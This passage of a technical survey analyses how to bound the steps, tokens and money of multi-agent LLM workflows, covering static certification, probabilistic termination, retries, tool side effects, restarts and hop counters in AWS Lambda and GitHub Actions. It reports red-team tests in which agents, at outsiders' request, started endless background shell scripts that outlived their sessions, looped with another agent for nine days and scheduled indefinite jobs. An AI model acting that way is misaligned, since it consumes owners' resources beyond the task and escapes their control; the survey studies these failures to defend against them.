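costwright mostly refuses features that earlier sections described as hard to bound. It does not certify LangGraph's Send construct, jumps whose destination the program chooses at run time, interruptions that wait for a person, or CrewAI's hierarchical mode, in which a manager agent hands out the work. The first release also refused every graph used as a node inside another. Later versions accept such a subgraph if the code defines it locally, under a single name, as a straight sequence of steps. They still refuse a subgraph that the program imports, builds in a loop, or equips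 with a retry policy. In all these cases the tool reports that it has no bound, which is the right choice for a proof.

A tool that only reads source code cannot detect some changes. For example, if the program replaces one of its own functions while it runs, the certificate no longer applies. costwright is also very new. PyPI's *recent updates for costwright* (2026) lists 17 releases in little more than 24 hours, so users have had little time to find errors in the translation.

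According to the documentation, a certificate for 1,000 super-steps gives a dollar limit only if every model call has a token cap and the provider does not bill for more than the cap allows. A separate command, `costwright caps`, finds calls without a cap and proposes the right setting for each provider. It warns that interleaved and adaptive reasoning weaken the cap for Anthropic's models, but Anthropic's and AWS's current pages do not support this claim. Output caps do not limit the prompts, so the developer still has to bound the growth of the message history.

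### Default limits and the survey of 254 workflows

A framework's default limit can be too high to protect a budget. According to costwright's documentation, LangGraph's default in Python rose from 25 to 1,000 super-steps in version 1.0.6, before rising again to 10,007. Suppose each super-step makes one call with a full context window of 200,000 tokens, at $3 per million input tokens. The input then costs at most $15 under a limit of 25, $600 under 1,000, and about $6,000 under 10,007.

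To find out how often developers rely on such defaults, costwright's developer examined 254 workflows from 45 public repositories. Among the workflows with a loop, 88% had only a framework's default limit or no limit at all. Only 12% of the model calls in the code had an explicit token cap.

These percentages describe a narrow sample of public code. LangGraph accounts for 204 of the 254 workflows, so the survey provides little evidence about CrewAI or OpenAI's library. Each repository contributed between five and six workflows on average, and workflows from the same repository probably reflect the same developers' habits, so the sample contains less independent evidence than 254 unrelated workflows would. Where a project did not declare its LangGraph version, the developer assumed 1.0.6 or later, which affects how high the default was but not whether the workflow relied on it.

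The developer reports that costwright never wrongly rejected a workflow, but only three rejections remained to be checked. The 88% also depends on which limits costwright recognises. A counter hidden in a routing function could cause an error, just as settings kept in Python code caused errors in Liu's configuration checker.

The model's context window still limits a call that has no token cap, but a ceiling based on that window can be hundreds of times higher than one based on a cap of 1,000 tokens. The bound also counts the unused part of the allowance again in every later prompt. For most of the calls in the survey, adding a cap would lower the provable bound on cost more than any refinement of the step count.

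## Expected run length when failure is treated as random

A worst-case bound limits what a run can cost, but an operator who runs the same workflow a thousand times a day also needs to know what it usually costs. The two can differ widely. In the earlier repair example, a run can take up to 42 attempts, but it takes only four if all four steps succeed on the first try.

Costs vary even when the task stays the same. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) compared repeated runs of the same coding problems and found that the most expensive runs generally cost twice as much as the cheapest. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) cites a 30-fold cost difference between two identical runs, but finds that the distribution of costs takes little effort to predict.

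Unlike the worst-case proofs, an average depends on how often the language model succeeds.

### Termination with probability one and finite expected run time

*On the Hardness of Almost-Sure Termination* (2015) defines two properties of programs that make random choices. A program terminates almost surely if it ends with probability one, and positively almost surely if its expected running time is also finite.

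Suppose the verifying agent in the research pipeline accepts each draft with probability at least 0.5 and can send drafts back any number of times. The chance of *n* rejections in a row is at most 0.5ⁿ, which tends to zero as *n* grows. The pipeline therefore terminates almost surely, meaning that an endless run still exists in the model but has probability zero.

A program that terminates with probability 1 can still take infinitely long on average. *Positive Almost-Sure Termination of Polynomial Random Walks* (Winkler and Kovács, 2025) gives the standard example, a number that rises or falls by one with equal probability until it reaches zero. A workflow can behave the same way. Suppose an agent answers one question at a time, and each answer has a 50% chance of raising two follow-up questions. If one question leads to *E* answers on average, then *E* = 1 + 0.5 × 2*E* = 1 + *E*, which no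 finite number satisfies. If the chance of follow-ups is 40%, the equation becomes *E* = 1 + 0.8*E*, and the average is five answers.

Many workflows also contain choices with no known probability, such as which agent runs next. *Positive Almost-Sure Termination* (2023) defines the property in its title as a finite expected run time however those choices turn out. It also defines a stronger property, bounded termination, in which one finite number limits the expected run time across all possible choices. An operator who wants a single figure for a budget needs this stronger property.

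### One stage and four stages

Suppose each attempt at a stage succeeds with probability at least δ, whatever happened in earlier attempts. The first *k* attempts then all fail with probability at most (1 − δ)ᵏ. The expected number of attempts *N* is the sum of the probabilities that the stage needs more than *k* attempts:

E[*N*] = Σ P(*N* > *k*) ≤ 1 + (1 − δ) + (1 − δ)² + … = 1/δ.

Expected values add, so four stages in sequence need at most 4/δ attempts on average. With δ = 0.5, the bound is two attempts per stage and eight in total. If the stages have different success rates, the bound is 1/δ₁ + 1/δ₂ + 1/δ₃ + 1/δ₄.

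The potential method gives the same result if every unfinished stage has a potential of 1/δ. Each attempt removes its stage's potential with probability at least δ, so it lowers the total by at least one on average.

### The 4/δ bound

Dantas, Cordeiro and colleagues (2025), in *The 4/δ Bound*, apply this calculation to systems in which a language model works with a formal verifier. Their model is a Markov chain, a random process whose next state depends only on its current state. It has four stages:

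1. The language model writes code or a specification.
2. A compiler checks it for errors.
3. The system looks for loop invariants, statements that remain true on every pass through a loop.
4. An automatic solver tries to prove the program correct.

Each attempt moves the work to the next stage with probability δ and otherwise leaves it at the current stage. After the fourth stage, the work reaches a final state, Verified, and stays there. Dantas and colleagues prove that the work reaches Verified with probability one for any δ above zero, and that this takes 4/δ attempts on average.

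The proof of the average is correct under these assumptions, but they are strong. δ must be the same at every stage and throughout the run, and a failure must never send the work back to an earlier stage. In practice, the solver may fail because the code is wrong. If every failure sent the work back to the first stage, the average for δ = 0.5 would be 30 attempts instead of eight.

Two other formulas in the paper are wrong. The first gives the average number of attempts as 4/δ − 3, which would mean that a system with δ = 1 completes four stages in one attempt. The second is a tail bound, which limits the probability of needing more than *k* attempts to a constant times (1 − δ)ᵏ. For a chain with four identical stages, the bound needs an extra factor that grows like *k*³. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026), which fits Markov chains to records of agent runs, includes such a polynomial factor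 in its version. With δ = 0.5, the constant given by Dantas and colleagues is at most 8, so the bound implies that no more than 1% of runs need more than ten attempts. In their own simulation, the 99th percentile was 17 attempts.

That simulation ran 10,000 trials for each of nine values of δ from 0.1 to 0.9. Each trial added four random numbers drawn from the distribution assumed in the theorem, with no language model or verifier involved. All 90,000 trials took about 0.10 seconds of processor time. The average for δ = 0.5 was 8.012, compared with the predicted 8. This confirms the arithmetic but provides no evidence that real systems behave like the chain. Dantas and colleagues leave tests with real language models to future work.

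They also call 4/δ a "hard limit on computational costs", but it is the average number of attempts, and a run can exceed it. With δ = 0.5, the average is eight attempts, and about 36% of runs need more.

### Tasks with different success rates

Dantas and colleagues take typical values of δ from published test results. One is 0.479, the single-attempt success rate of Baldur, a system that writes mathematical proofs. This figure is an average over many theorems, so it would be the same if Baldur always proved the same 47.9% of them and never proved the rest. In that case, retrying a failed proof would achieve nothing.

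Suppose 95% of tasks succeed with probability 0.5 per attempt and the other 5% are impossible. The average success rate on the first attempt is 0.475, so the formula 1/δ gives about 2.1 attempts. But an impossible task never ends, so the true average without a cap is infinite. With a cap of *m* attempts, a possible task takes 2(1 − 0.5ᵐ) attempts on average and an impossible one takes *m*:

| Cap on attempts | Average attempts per task | Tasks solved |
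|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.8 | 83.1% |
| 5 | 2.1 | 92.0% |
| 10 | 2.4 | 94.9% |
| 100 | 6.9 | 95.0% |
| None | Infinite | 95.0% |

Each failure also makes it more likely that the task is impossible. The chance of success falls from 47.5% on the first attempt to 1.8% on the tenth, so raising the cap from 10 to 100 nearly triples the average number of attempts but solves almost no extra tasks.

The average number of attempts can be infinite even if every task is possible. Suppose success probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The chance that a random task is still unfinished after *k* attempts is then 1/(*k* + 1), and the expected number of attempts is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which has no finite sum. Every task eventually succeeds with probability one, so the workflow terminates almost surely, but not positively almost surely because the expected number of attempts is infinite. Capping each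 task at ten attempts reduces the average to 2.9.

Measurements suggest that real tasks can vary this much. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025), the failure rate on each mathematics problem fell exponentially with the number of attempts, *k*. The average over all problems fell only as a power law, in proportion to *k*^(−*b*) for a fixed positive *b*, because of the hardest problems. In *More Bang for the Buck* (2026), Meir, Keidar and colleagues show that the average number of attempts is infinite if the exponent *b* is between 0 and 1. They measured 0.34 for a small Llama model on 164 programming problems. They could not estimate *b* for two larger models, which solved nearly all the problems within a few rounds.

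Their remedy is to try each problem once, move the failures to the back of the queue, and continue with the next. They prove that this minimises the average number of attempts per solved problem when the supply of problems is unlimited. A finite queue still needs a cap, because a single impossible problem would otherwise keep returning.

### Why repeated attempts are correlated

Attempts by one model on one task share instructions, tools and gaps in the model's knowledge. In *Bank-World*, Rupawalla (2026) gave each of four current models eight attempts at each of 50 simulated banking tasks. On the 25 tasks that involved a conversation with a simulated bank employee, GPT-6.1 Sol succeeded in 42.5% of attempts. If all attempts had been independent, each with that probability of success, we would expect it to fail all eight attempts on fewer than one task. It did so on 11 tasks, and succeeded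 every time on another five.

The errors were often identical too. In a task to divide $40,000 among three partners, Gemini 4 Argon failed all eight attempts and Grok 4.7 failed seven. All 15 failed attempts gave the same wrong payments, consistent with leaving out one $275 item.

*Measuring the Unmeasurable* proves that if attempts share a hidden condition, such as task difficulty, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is no higher than the formula for independent attempts gives. The chance is strictly lower when there are two or more attempts and the success probability varies with that condition.

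The attempts in *Bank-World* were separate runs, but when an agent retries within a run, earlier failures can change what it does next. In *The Debugging Decay Index* (2025), coding models' ability to fix their own errors usually drops sharply after the third attempt. If the success probability starts at 0.5 and halves after each failure, about 29% of runs never succeed, even though every attempt has some chance of success.

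*Why Retrying Fails* (2026) proves that clearing the failed attempt from the prompt reduces the number of attempts in a mathematical model where past failures raise the error rate. In tests on small language models, *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) found that having a failed tool call in the prompt raised the probability of repeating it from 0.06 to 0.54, but deleting the failure made exact repeats 2.6 times as frequent and did not change task success. Deletion restores the prompt that led to the failed call, so a language model that always picks its most likely answer makes the same call again. To avoid this, the prompt has to change in some other way.

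### Expected token cost

*Computing with Agentic Oracles* (Wang, 2026) extends the calculation from attempts to tokens. A program sends queries to an oracle, meaning any outside system that answers them. If the program can recognise a correct answer, and each call succeeds independently with probability *p* and uses *c* tokens on average, the expected total is *c*/*p* tokens. If the task needs *L* successful steps and every mistake is reversible, the expected total is *cL*/*p*, which for four steps matches the 4/δ result.

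Both formulas assume the same average cost for every call, but retries often lengthen the prompt. If the first prompt has *s* tokens and each failure adds *g*, the expected input is *s*/*p* + *g*(1 − *p*)/*p*² tokens. With *s* = 2,000, *g* = 1,500 and *p* = 0.1, that is 155,000 tokens, compared with 2,000/0.1 = 20,000 if the prompt didn't grow.

Wang also covers mistakes that make the goal unreachable, such as deleting the only copy of a file. Let *p* be the probability that a call makes progress and π the probability that it ruins the task. The probability of completing *L* steps is (*p*/(*p* + π))ᴸ, and the expected number of calls is

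(1 − (*p*/(*p* + π))ᴸ)/π.

For four steps with *p* = 0.5 and π = 0.05, the workflow succeeds 68% of the time and makes 6.3 calls on average, compared with eight calls when π = 0. The average falls because some runs fail early, so a low average can be a sign of an unreliable workflow. If every route to the goal contains ten steps that each have at least a 5% chance of ruining the task, no strategy succeeds more than 60% of the time, whatever its token budget.

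Another theorem shows that when the program can check the models' answers, the cheapest order is to try them by cost divided by success probability, lowest first. If one model costs 1 cent and succeeds 40% of the time, and another costs 5 cents and succeeds 80% of the time, starting with the cheaper model costs 4 cents on average, while starting with the other costs 5.2 cents. The theorem assumes the models' outcomes are independent, so it doesn't apply if they fail on the same tasks.

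All these formulas depend on the average cost of a call. Wang points out that when the oracle is itself an agent, the calling program generally cannot estimate this cost from the query and the answer, because the agent may have called other models, used tools or retried internally. In that case, the operator needs usage data from the provider.

### A compliance workflow that stops by design

*Constrained Process Maps for Multi-Agent Generative AI Workflows* (Joshi and Rudow, 2026) uses probabilities but does not rely on them for termination. In its workflow, a worker agent labels whether a chatbot's reply about self-harm is safe. If the worker is uncertain, a triage agent passes the case to a risk agent or a legal agent, and a case that remains uncertain goes to a human reviewer. The paper models the workflow as a finite-horizon Markov decision process, which is a Markov chain with a choice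 of action at each step and a fixed maximum number of steps.

No path leads back to an earlier agent, so every case ends with a label or a human review after at most three steps. The correct limit is the length of the longest path through the process map. Joshi and Rudow derive the limit from the map's diameter, but the diameter measures shortest paths. If each agent answers *n* times and takes a majority vote, a case uses at most 3*n* model calls.

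They tested the workflow with GPT-5 on 112 examples, repeating each configuration five times:

| | Single agent | Workflow, *n* = 1 | Workflow, *n* = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 69.8% | 88.0% | 84.3% |
| Cases sent to human review | 17.2 | 0.2 | 4.2 |
| Unsafe replies labelled safe | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Time in seconds | 17.7 | 12.3 | 83.6 |

An operator could use such figures to plan for staffing and delays. The figures may not hold for other kinds of cases, but the three-step limit does.

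### What an estimated probability can support

Past runs cannot prove that an uncapped loop has a finite average number of attempts. Suppose a workflow has solved all 300 tasks in a random sample. If 1% of all tasks were impossible, this would still happen about 5% of the time, and even a far smaller share would make the average infinite. A cap of ten attempts makes the average possible to estimate, because an undetected 1% of impossible tasks then adds less than 0.1 attempts to it.

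With a cap, estimated probabilities can also be used to set a budget for many runs. In the example with 5% impossible tasks, a thousand tasks take about 2,400 attempts on average. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about sums of bounded random quantities, the chance of needing more than 2,900 is at most about 0.2%. The cap guarantees a maximum of 10,000. The 0.2% bound requires the tasks to be independent, so a provider outage or a model update that affects all of them at once could invalidate it.

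An operator can test some of these assumptions on recorded runs. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* describes a method that checks whether a fitted Markov chain reproduces the observed run lengths, and whether the next step depends on earlier states as well as the current one. When simulated records had that dependence, the second check always rejected the chain, but the run-length check never did. The method has so far been validated only on simulated records.

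No test of this kind can guarantee that a particular run will stop or stay under a given price. A user may submit an impossible task on purpose, and the language model may return the same wrong answer every time. Either guarantee requires a counter that ends the run whatever the success rate.

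## What happens outside the model: tool side effects and restarts

The bounds so far limit the steps, tokens and money that one run can use. But a tool can also send an email, charge a credit card or start another program, and the work that follows may lie outside the model. People act outside it too. They may leave an approval request unanswered, or start the workflow again after it has stopped. The main models of agent workflows make different assumptions about both:

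| Model | Tools | People | What the result covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ_A, by Liu | Total functions, which return a result for every input | No construct of their own | Rounds and cost of one invocation |
| ZipperGen, by Bollig and colleagues | Opaque functions with a known type of result | Opaque functions, like tools | Freedom from deadlock |
| Bounded loops, by Bhardwaj and colleagues | Every call to a worker or gate ends | Excludes runs that wait for a person | Attempts in one run |
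| *costwright* | Counts the workflow's steps, not a tool's outside effects | Refuses to certify interrupts | Steps in one run |

In λ_A, a tool call applies a mathematical function to its input and continues with the result. Such a function has no side effects, so in this model paying a supplier twice differs from paying once only by the extra call. Bhardwaj and colleagues model side effects, but only on files, and they assume that a worker can write only under one directory. An agent that edits code in a sandbox meets this condition, but an agent with an email account does not. Their bound on attempts still holds for the email agent, but it does not limit the work that the agent's emails trigger.

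### Calls that never return

To include a timeout in a Petri net, the developer splits the tool call into three transitions. *Call* puts a token in a place `waiting`, and either *reply* or *timeout* removes it. A plain net has no clock, so *timeout* can fire immediately after *call*. The net therefore includes runs in which every tool call fails, however long the real time limit is. The step bound has to cover those runs. To prove that every run delivers something, the developer needs code that has a fallback for each failed call.

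When a tool call times out, the program stops waiting, but the tool may keep working. If a database query takes twelve minutes and the program gives up after ten, the database may still finish the query and bill for it. If the program then retries, two copies of the query run at once. A bound on pending work has to count the abandoned query until the database finishes it or the program cancels it, so *timeout* should move the token to a place called `abandoned` instead of deleting it.

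Some calls are also hard to cut short. The engine built by Bhardwaj and colleagues stops a worker that reaches its time limit, but it never interrupts a gate, because an unfinished check gives no verdict. They accept that the last check may push a run a few seconds over its limit. A check that hangs would hold up the run forever, so their theorem has to assume that every gate finishes.

### Tools that start other work

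In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave a group of agents email accounts, a chat server and unrestricted shell access, and had twenty researchers try to break them over two weeks. One researcher asked an agent called Ash to write the time of its last check into a file and then monitor that file, so that every check would change the file. Ash wrote two shell scripts, both infinite loops, one to update the file and one to monitor it. It started both in the background and reported that the setup was complete.

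Ash's own run ended normally. A proof that it takes at most twenty turns would have been correct, but the owner's server would still have kept running the scripts after the last turn. To cover the scripts, the model needs a transition that puts a token in a new place, `job`, and more transitions to represent what the job does.

In the research pipeline with five units of fuel, for example, each analysis might start one indexing job of at most four steps. If a token in `job` has weight 4, a fuel token needs weight 6 instead of 2, and the bound rises from 11 steps to 1 + 5 × 6 = 31. This bound is too high for a run in which the analysis agent rarely starts a job, because the net counts one job for every analysis.

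The calculation also requires a limit on the job itself. An unrestricted shell can start any program, so a valid model of it must allow any number of endless jobs, and no bound exists. The developer has to replace the shell with a narrower tool, such as one that starts only jobs with a time limit and uses up fuel for each one.

Sometimes the other work is another agent. Hou and colleagues list re-entry into an agent through a tool among the causes of 17 of their 68 confirmed loops. An analyser could find those loops because they were visible in the source code of a single project, but a background script that an agent writes during the run is not in the source code.

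Tools can also use up resources that the bound doesn't cover. In another test by Shapira and colleagues, a researcher asked two agents to remember every conversation, and their memory files grew with each message. The researcher then sent about ten emails with attachments of roughly 10 MB each, after which the owner's email server stopped working. Storage needs its own counter because a token limit doesn't restrict it.

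### Retries that repeat a payment

If the research agent buys a dataset for $40 and the payment service's reply gets lost, the program can't determine whether the purchase went through. If the program retries twice, it may pay $120. In the repair example with up to 42 attempts, a worker that makes the purchase on every attempt could spend $1,680, even if the language-model calls stay within their budget.

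An idempotency key is a unique label that the program attaches to a payment request to prevent repeated charges. The payment service stores the key with the result. When another request arrives with the same key, the service returns the stored result without charging again.

A Petri net can model this with two places, `unpaid` and `paid`, and one token that starts in `unpaid`. *Pay* moves the token to `paid` and costs $40. *Repeat* takes the token from `paid`, puts it back, and costs nothing. The program therefore pays at most $40, however many requests it sends. But *Repeat* can fire forever, so limiting the number of requests still requires a separate counter.

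The net models one purchase exactly, but each further purchase needs its own pair of places. If a language model decides how many datasets to buy, the developer has to either cap the number or put all purchases in one shared pair of places. With a shared pair, the net no longer records which reply belongs to which request.

The key has to stay the same when the program retries, because the service treats an attempt with a new key as a new purchase. A repeat purchase can also happen if the language model responds to the error by requesting the dataset again in different words. Interruptions can cause repeats too, because LangGraph reruns interrupted nodes. If a node pays first and then asks a person for approval, the payment code runs again when the person answers.

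### Shared state that wakes another workflow

GitHub Actions runs automated workflows when something happens in a code repository, such as a new commit or a new bug report. GitHub's *Triggering a workflow* gives the example of a workflow that adds the label "triage" to every new report. If the workflow uses a personal access token, the label starts every other workflow that runs on new labels. A model of only the first workflow leaves out these later runs, because it ends when the first workflow adds the label.

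Two workflows that each take one step can therefore trigger each other forever. One might add a label after every edit to a report, while the other edits the report after every new label. The developer can detect this by joining the two nets at the shared places `label` and `edit`. The linear termination test then fails, as it did for the research pipeline with unlimited send-backs.

The joined net must contain every workflow that reacts to the shared data, including other teams' workflows. If the developer can't list them all, the model has to assume that each label could start any amount of work, so it no longer gives a bound. The net can also contain loops that can't happen in the real system. If the second workflow reacts only to the label "urgent", the loop above can't happen, but the net still contains it because a plain place records only that someone added a label, not which one.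 Using a separate place for each label removes the false loop but makes the net larger.

### Restarts after a crash

A counter in a program's memory disappears when the program crashes. Bhardwaj and colleagues therefore count repairs from the ledger, a permanent record to which the engine adds each repair. They removed this safeguard to check that their tests would detect its absence. The test ran forever instead of failing, because each restart reset the repair count to zero and allowed the run to repair again.

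If a process manager restarts a crashed program up to five times, a counter in memory resets with each restart, so the proved limit of 42 attempts becomes six times as large, or 252. A stored counter keeps the limit at 42, provided that the program records each attempt before it starts. If the program records attempts only when they finish, a crash during an attempt leaves it uncounted, and a task that always crashes the program never uses up its budget.

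### Why an open workflow has no total bound

Re-triggering happens when a person, a schedule or another system starts a new run, often in response to what an earlier run produced. A Petri net can represent this with one more transition, *arrive*, which puts a token in `start`. *Arrive* has no input place, so nothing can disable it and it can fire forever. The workflow also fails the linear termination test, because *arrive* only adds tokens and so can't lower the total weight, whatever weights the developer chooses. A workflow that anyone can start at any time therefore has no bound on its total cost.

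A conditional bound still holds:

total cost ≤ number of runs × bound per run.

In the priced version of the research pipeline, a run with five units of fuel costs at most 27 cents. If every arrival brings its own five units, each one adds 27 cents to the total weight, so *n* runs cost at most 27*n* cents. Giving each run a fresh budget therefore acts like a repair that refills the budget. Liu states λ_A's cost limit in the same conditional form, as $0.20 "per invocation", so a thousand invocations can cost $200.

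A budget shared among all runs limits the total cost only if every step that costs money draws on it, including the first. If the runs share five units of fuel and each arrival adds only a token in `start`, the ceiling for *n* runs is 25 + 2*n* cents. It still grows with the number of runs because the research step costs 2 cents and uses no fuel.

Schedules limit the rate of new runs but not their total number. According to GitHub's *Events that trigger workflows*, the shortest interval for a scheduled workflow is five minutes. One such schedule starts at most 288 runs a day, so a workflow limited to 27 cents per run costs at most $77.76 a day. GitHub also disables scheduled workflows in a public repository after 60 days without activity, so the schedule in an abandoned repository can start at most 17,280 runs, costing at most $4,665.60. If the workflow's own commits count as activity, the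 cut-off never takes effect.

Multiplying by the number of runs also assumes that every run has the same bound, which may be false when agents keep notes from one run to the next. The agents in the study by Shapira and colleagues ran on OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that adds several files to the prompt at every turn, and could edit those files. In the earlier example, a run has 20 calls and uses at most 325,000 input tokens. If each run adds 500 tokens to a file that every later call includes, the bound rises by 10,000 tokens per run. A hundred runs can then use 82 million input tokens instead of 32.5 million. Limiting the file's size restores a fixed bound per run.

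### Counters carried from run to run

When runs start other runs, a hop counter can limit the whole family. The first run has depth 0. Each run passes its depth plus one to the runs it starts, and a run at the maximum depth may not start any.

If each run can start three more and the maximum depth is 4, the largest possible family looks like this:

| Depth | Runs at this depth | Runs so far |
|---|---|---|
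| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 | 9 | 13 |
| 3 | 27 | 40 |
| 4 | 81 | 121 |

If no run costs more than $5, the family costs at most 121 × $5 = $605.

The figure of 121 depends on both limits. Without a maximum depth, a family can grow forever even if each run starts at most three others. With a maximum depth but no limit on how many runs each run can start, every family still ends as long as each run starts only finitely many others, but nobody can say in advance how large it could get. The $605 covers only one outside trigger, so if customers start ten families a day, the ceiling is $6,050 a day.

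The depth counter must also carry over from each run to the next. If a run starts another by posting a message that omits the depth, the new run's count starts again at zero. Alternatively, all runs in a family can share one stored counter, but each run must be able to reach the store and must still have its family's identifier.

### Loop protection in AWS Lambda

Amazon's Lambda service runs short functions in response to events. In a typical loop, a function reads a message from a queue and writes its result to the same queue, which starts the function again. AWS's *Use Lambda recursive loop detection to prevent infinite loops* describes a hop counter that detects such loops. Supported services attach metadata to each event, and Amazon's programming library increases a count in that metadata when the function sends the event on. After approximately 16 invocations in one chain of requests,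 Lambda stops the next one and notifies the account's owner. The protection is on by default, and AWS extended it to all its commercial regions in August 2026 (AWS, 2026).

The count travels with each event, so it appears to limit the depth of a chain but not the number of branches. If every invocation wrote three messages, sixteen levels would allow more than 21 million invocations. A function can cause this kind of branching by accident if it writes its message and then crashes. AWS does not count automatic retries as recursion, so every retry may write another copy, and each copy can continue the chain.

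The counter also covers only some routes. AWS lists four supported services besides Lambda: SQS and SNS for messages, S3 for file storage, and custom event buses in EventBridge. Loops go undetected if they pass through the DynamoDB database or if the function uses an old version of the library. An agent that posts to an outside website, which then calls the function again, would probably also start a new chain. Owners can turn the protection off for functions that are meant to call themselves.

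After Lambda detects a loop, the queue keeps resending the message until it reaches the queue's retry limit, and Lambda blocks the function each time. If the owner has configured Lambda to send blocked events to a second queue that also starts the function, this creates another loop. The email warning can take up to three and a half hours to arrive.

A hop counter can also stop legitimate work. When a function receives several messages in one batch, Lambda uses the highest count among them. If that count exceeds 16, Lambda drops the whole batch, including messages that were never part of a loop.

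Amazon's limit is hard to use in a proof because it is approximate and has exceptions. A developer who needs a guaranteed limit should put a separate counter in the message and check it in the function's own code. Amazon's limit is then a backup for loops the developer did not foresee.

### Rules for GitHub Actions and automatic email

GitHub mostly prevents workflow runs from triggering new ones. Each run receives a temporary credential, `GITHUB_TOKEN`, and according to GitHub, events that the run causes with this credential do not start new runs, with a few exceptions. For instance, if a workflow uses the credential to push a commit, the commit does not start the workflow again. This corresponds to a maximum depth of zero in the chain example.

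The rule has an exception for explicit requests to start a workflow, which GitHub always carries out, so a workflow can still end with a request to start itself. The rule also stops applying if developers replace the credential with a personal access token, which many have a reason to do because they want one workflow to start another. This may change only one line of the workflow, so an extractor has to check which credential each step uses before it leaves an edge out of the model.

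When workflows start one another through the `workflow_run` event, GitHub uses a depth limit instead. In GitHub's example, workflows A to F are each set to start the next, but only A to D run. If each workflow could start three others this way, there would be at most 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 = 40 runs. The limit does not apply to chains that use other events.

Email has had the same problem for much longer. *Automatic E-Mail Responses* (Moore, 2004), an internet standard for programs such as holiday auto-replies, reports occasional mail loops. It also reports cases of "sorcerer's apprentice mode", where one message causes several others, each of which triggers the same bug. This is the chain example with branching and no maximum depth.

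Every mail server that handles a message adds a line beginning "Received:". These lines serve as a rough hop count, and a long list of them suggests that the message is looping. A contributor to the discussion *what's not a trace field* recalls that early email standards more or less treated these lines as sufficient for detecting loops. But an automatic reply is a new message with no such lines, so the count restarts with every reply.

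In a passage quoted in *Autoresponder lameness* (2005), a thread on an internet-standards mailing list, Moore advises that answering an automatic response is inappropriate in most cases. The standard therefore allows, but does not require, a program to send its reply with an empty return address or one that never answers automatically. This helps only if the program at the other end respects the return address. An agent that reads a mailbox through a tool and writes a new message to the person named in the text could bypass the rule unless the developer builds it into the mail tool.

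### Loops between live agents

Shapira and colleagues tried four times to get agents into an endless loop. In the first attempt, Ash checked its files for changes, found one, waited about three minutes and stopped. The second attempt produced the two endless shell scripts. In the third, a researcher asked Ash to compare notes with another agent, Flux. Flux mistook its own earlier messages for those of a second copy of itself and began to post its source code for comparison. The exchange ended on its own after about six minutes.

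The fourth attempt succeeded. The researcher, who did not own either agent, told Ash and Flux to answer each other's messages with a comment and a follow-up question. The agents exchanged messages for at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens. During that time they designed a protocol for working together, and Flux set up a scheduled job to check indefinitely for new messages from Ash.

A limit on the length of each reply would not have prevented the loop, because each message started a new run that could end normally after posting its answer. The loop went through the chat channel, which appears in neither agent's program, so the developer could have found it only by modelling both agents and the channel together. Hou and colleagues found 14 conversations between agents with no limit on turns, in 13 projects, but a single program ran each conversation, so the missing limit was visible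 in its code.

The nine-day loop's 60,000 tokens would cost only 90 cents even if a provider billed them all at $15 per million, the output price in the earlier example. Longer messages or a faster exchange could make the same pattern far more expensive. The loop is a single case in an exploratory study, and the researcher explicitly asked for it. Most of the agents' actions began with a human request, and the agents rarely used their scheduling features to act independently, perhaps partly because those features often failed. The study therefore shows that a short instruction from an outsider can create an endless loop, but not how often agents enter one unprompted.

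OpenClaw can also re-trigger an agent without any message. By default, it starts a turn every 30 minutes, or 48 turns a day, for as long as the service runs. In each turn, the agent reads a checklist and acts on anything that needs attention. Because the agent can edit the checklist, one turn can leave work for the next, so a limit on each turn does not limit the whole task.

### Human approval

A person who has to approve each new run can stop a loop by not responding. ZipperGen supports such a check inside a workflow. Bollig and colleagues explain that a workflow can require approval before a payment or another outside action, and that the programs derived for the individual agents keep that order. The action can't happen before approval, but the run could wait forever if nobody responds. If the program sets a deadline, such as treating a week of silence as a refusal, every request has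 an outcome and the run can end.

Approval can also keep a loop going. Before June 2026, pull requests (proposed code changes) from GitHub's automation account could not start workflow runs. According to GitHub's *Bot-created pull requests can run workflows if approved* (2026), they now can if a user with write access approves. The old rule sometimes let people merge changes without the usual automated tests. The new rule fixes this, but an approved run may update the pull request, which creates another run that waits for approval, so each approval allows one more round of the loop.

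In a Petri net, an approval that starts a new run works like a repair, so it needs a counter that nothing refills. With three approvals and a limit of 27 cents per run, there are at most four runs, which cost at most $1.08 in total. Without the counter, approval doesn't limit the total cost, because a person may approve every request out of habit.

Shapira and colleagues began their experiments on loops after an incident in which two agents seemed unable to stop answering each other. The agents' owner panicked and shut one down. It later emerged that every few messages a user had prompted the agents to write more, so they had not been in an endless loop.

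## Checking that the running system keeps to the proved bound

A proved bound applies to the deployed program only if the program matches the model used in the proof. The developer may have changed the code since the proof, or the program may display a limit without enforcing it. An audit before deployment checks for such gaps. During each run, the program also has to stop any step that would break the bound.

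### Five questions for an audit

An auditor can ask these questions in order:

1. What exactly does the theorem state? "The workflow halts", "the workflow makes at most 42 attempts" and "the agents never deadlock" are different claims, and only the second gives an operator a number.
2. What is the theorem about? It may concern a Petri net, a program in a small calculus, or the deployed code itself.
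3. Who or what checked the proof? A person may have read it, or a proof assistant may have verified every step.
4. What does the proof assume? Common assumptions are that every call returns, that providers respect token caps and that nothing refills a counter.
5. What ties the object of the proof to the deployed code? The link may be a verified translation, an unverified extractor, or a developer's belief that the two match.

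The weak point of *costwright* is its translation of the developer's Python into its calculus. Lean has checked the theorem about the calculus, but the code that does the translation is unverified. For Liu's λ_A, the theorem itself is uncertain. The printed version fails for a loop body that calls itself twice, so the version checked in Coq must be different.

### What Lean checks in Lean4Agent

Lean is a proof assistant, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the stated definitions and axioms. *Lean4Agent* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses Lean to check agent workflows in three layers.

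The first layer checks the structure of the workflow graph, for example whether a run can reach each step and whether each step reads only variables that already exist. In one faulty workflow, four parallel searches save their results, but no step passes them to the step that should merge them. Lean can detect this without assuming anything about the language model.

The second layer gives each step preconditions, which must hold before it runs, and postconditions, which should hold afterwards. A language model writes these conditions from the step's instructions, and Lean checks that earlier steps establish whatever later steps require. In one example, a step returns a field called `snippets`, but the next step needs `passages` and `summary`, so Lean reports a missing condition. Wang and colleagues reviewed 1,460 of these conditions by hand and found 36 mistakes, but correcting them changed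 no workflow's result.

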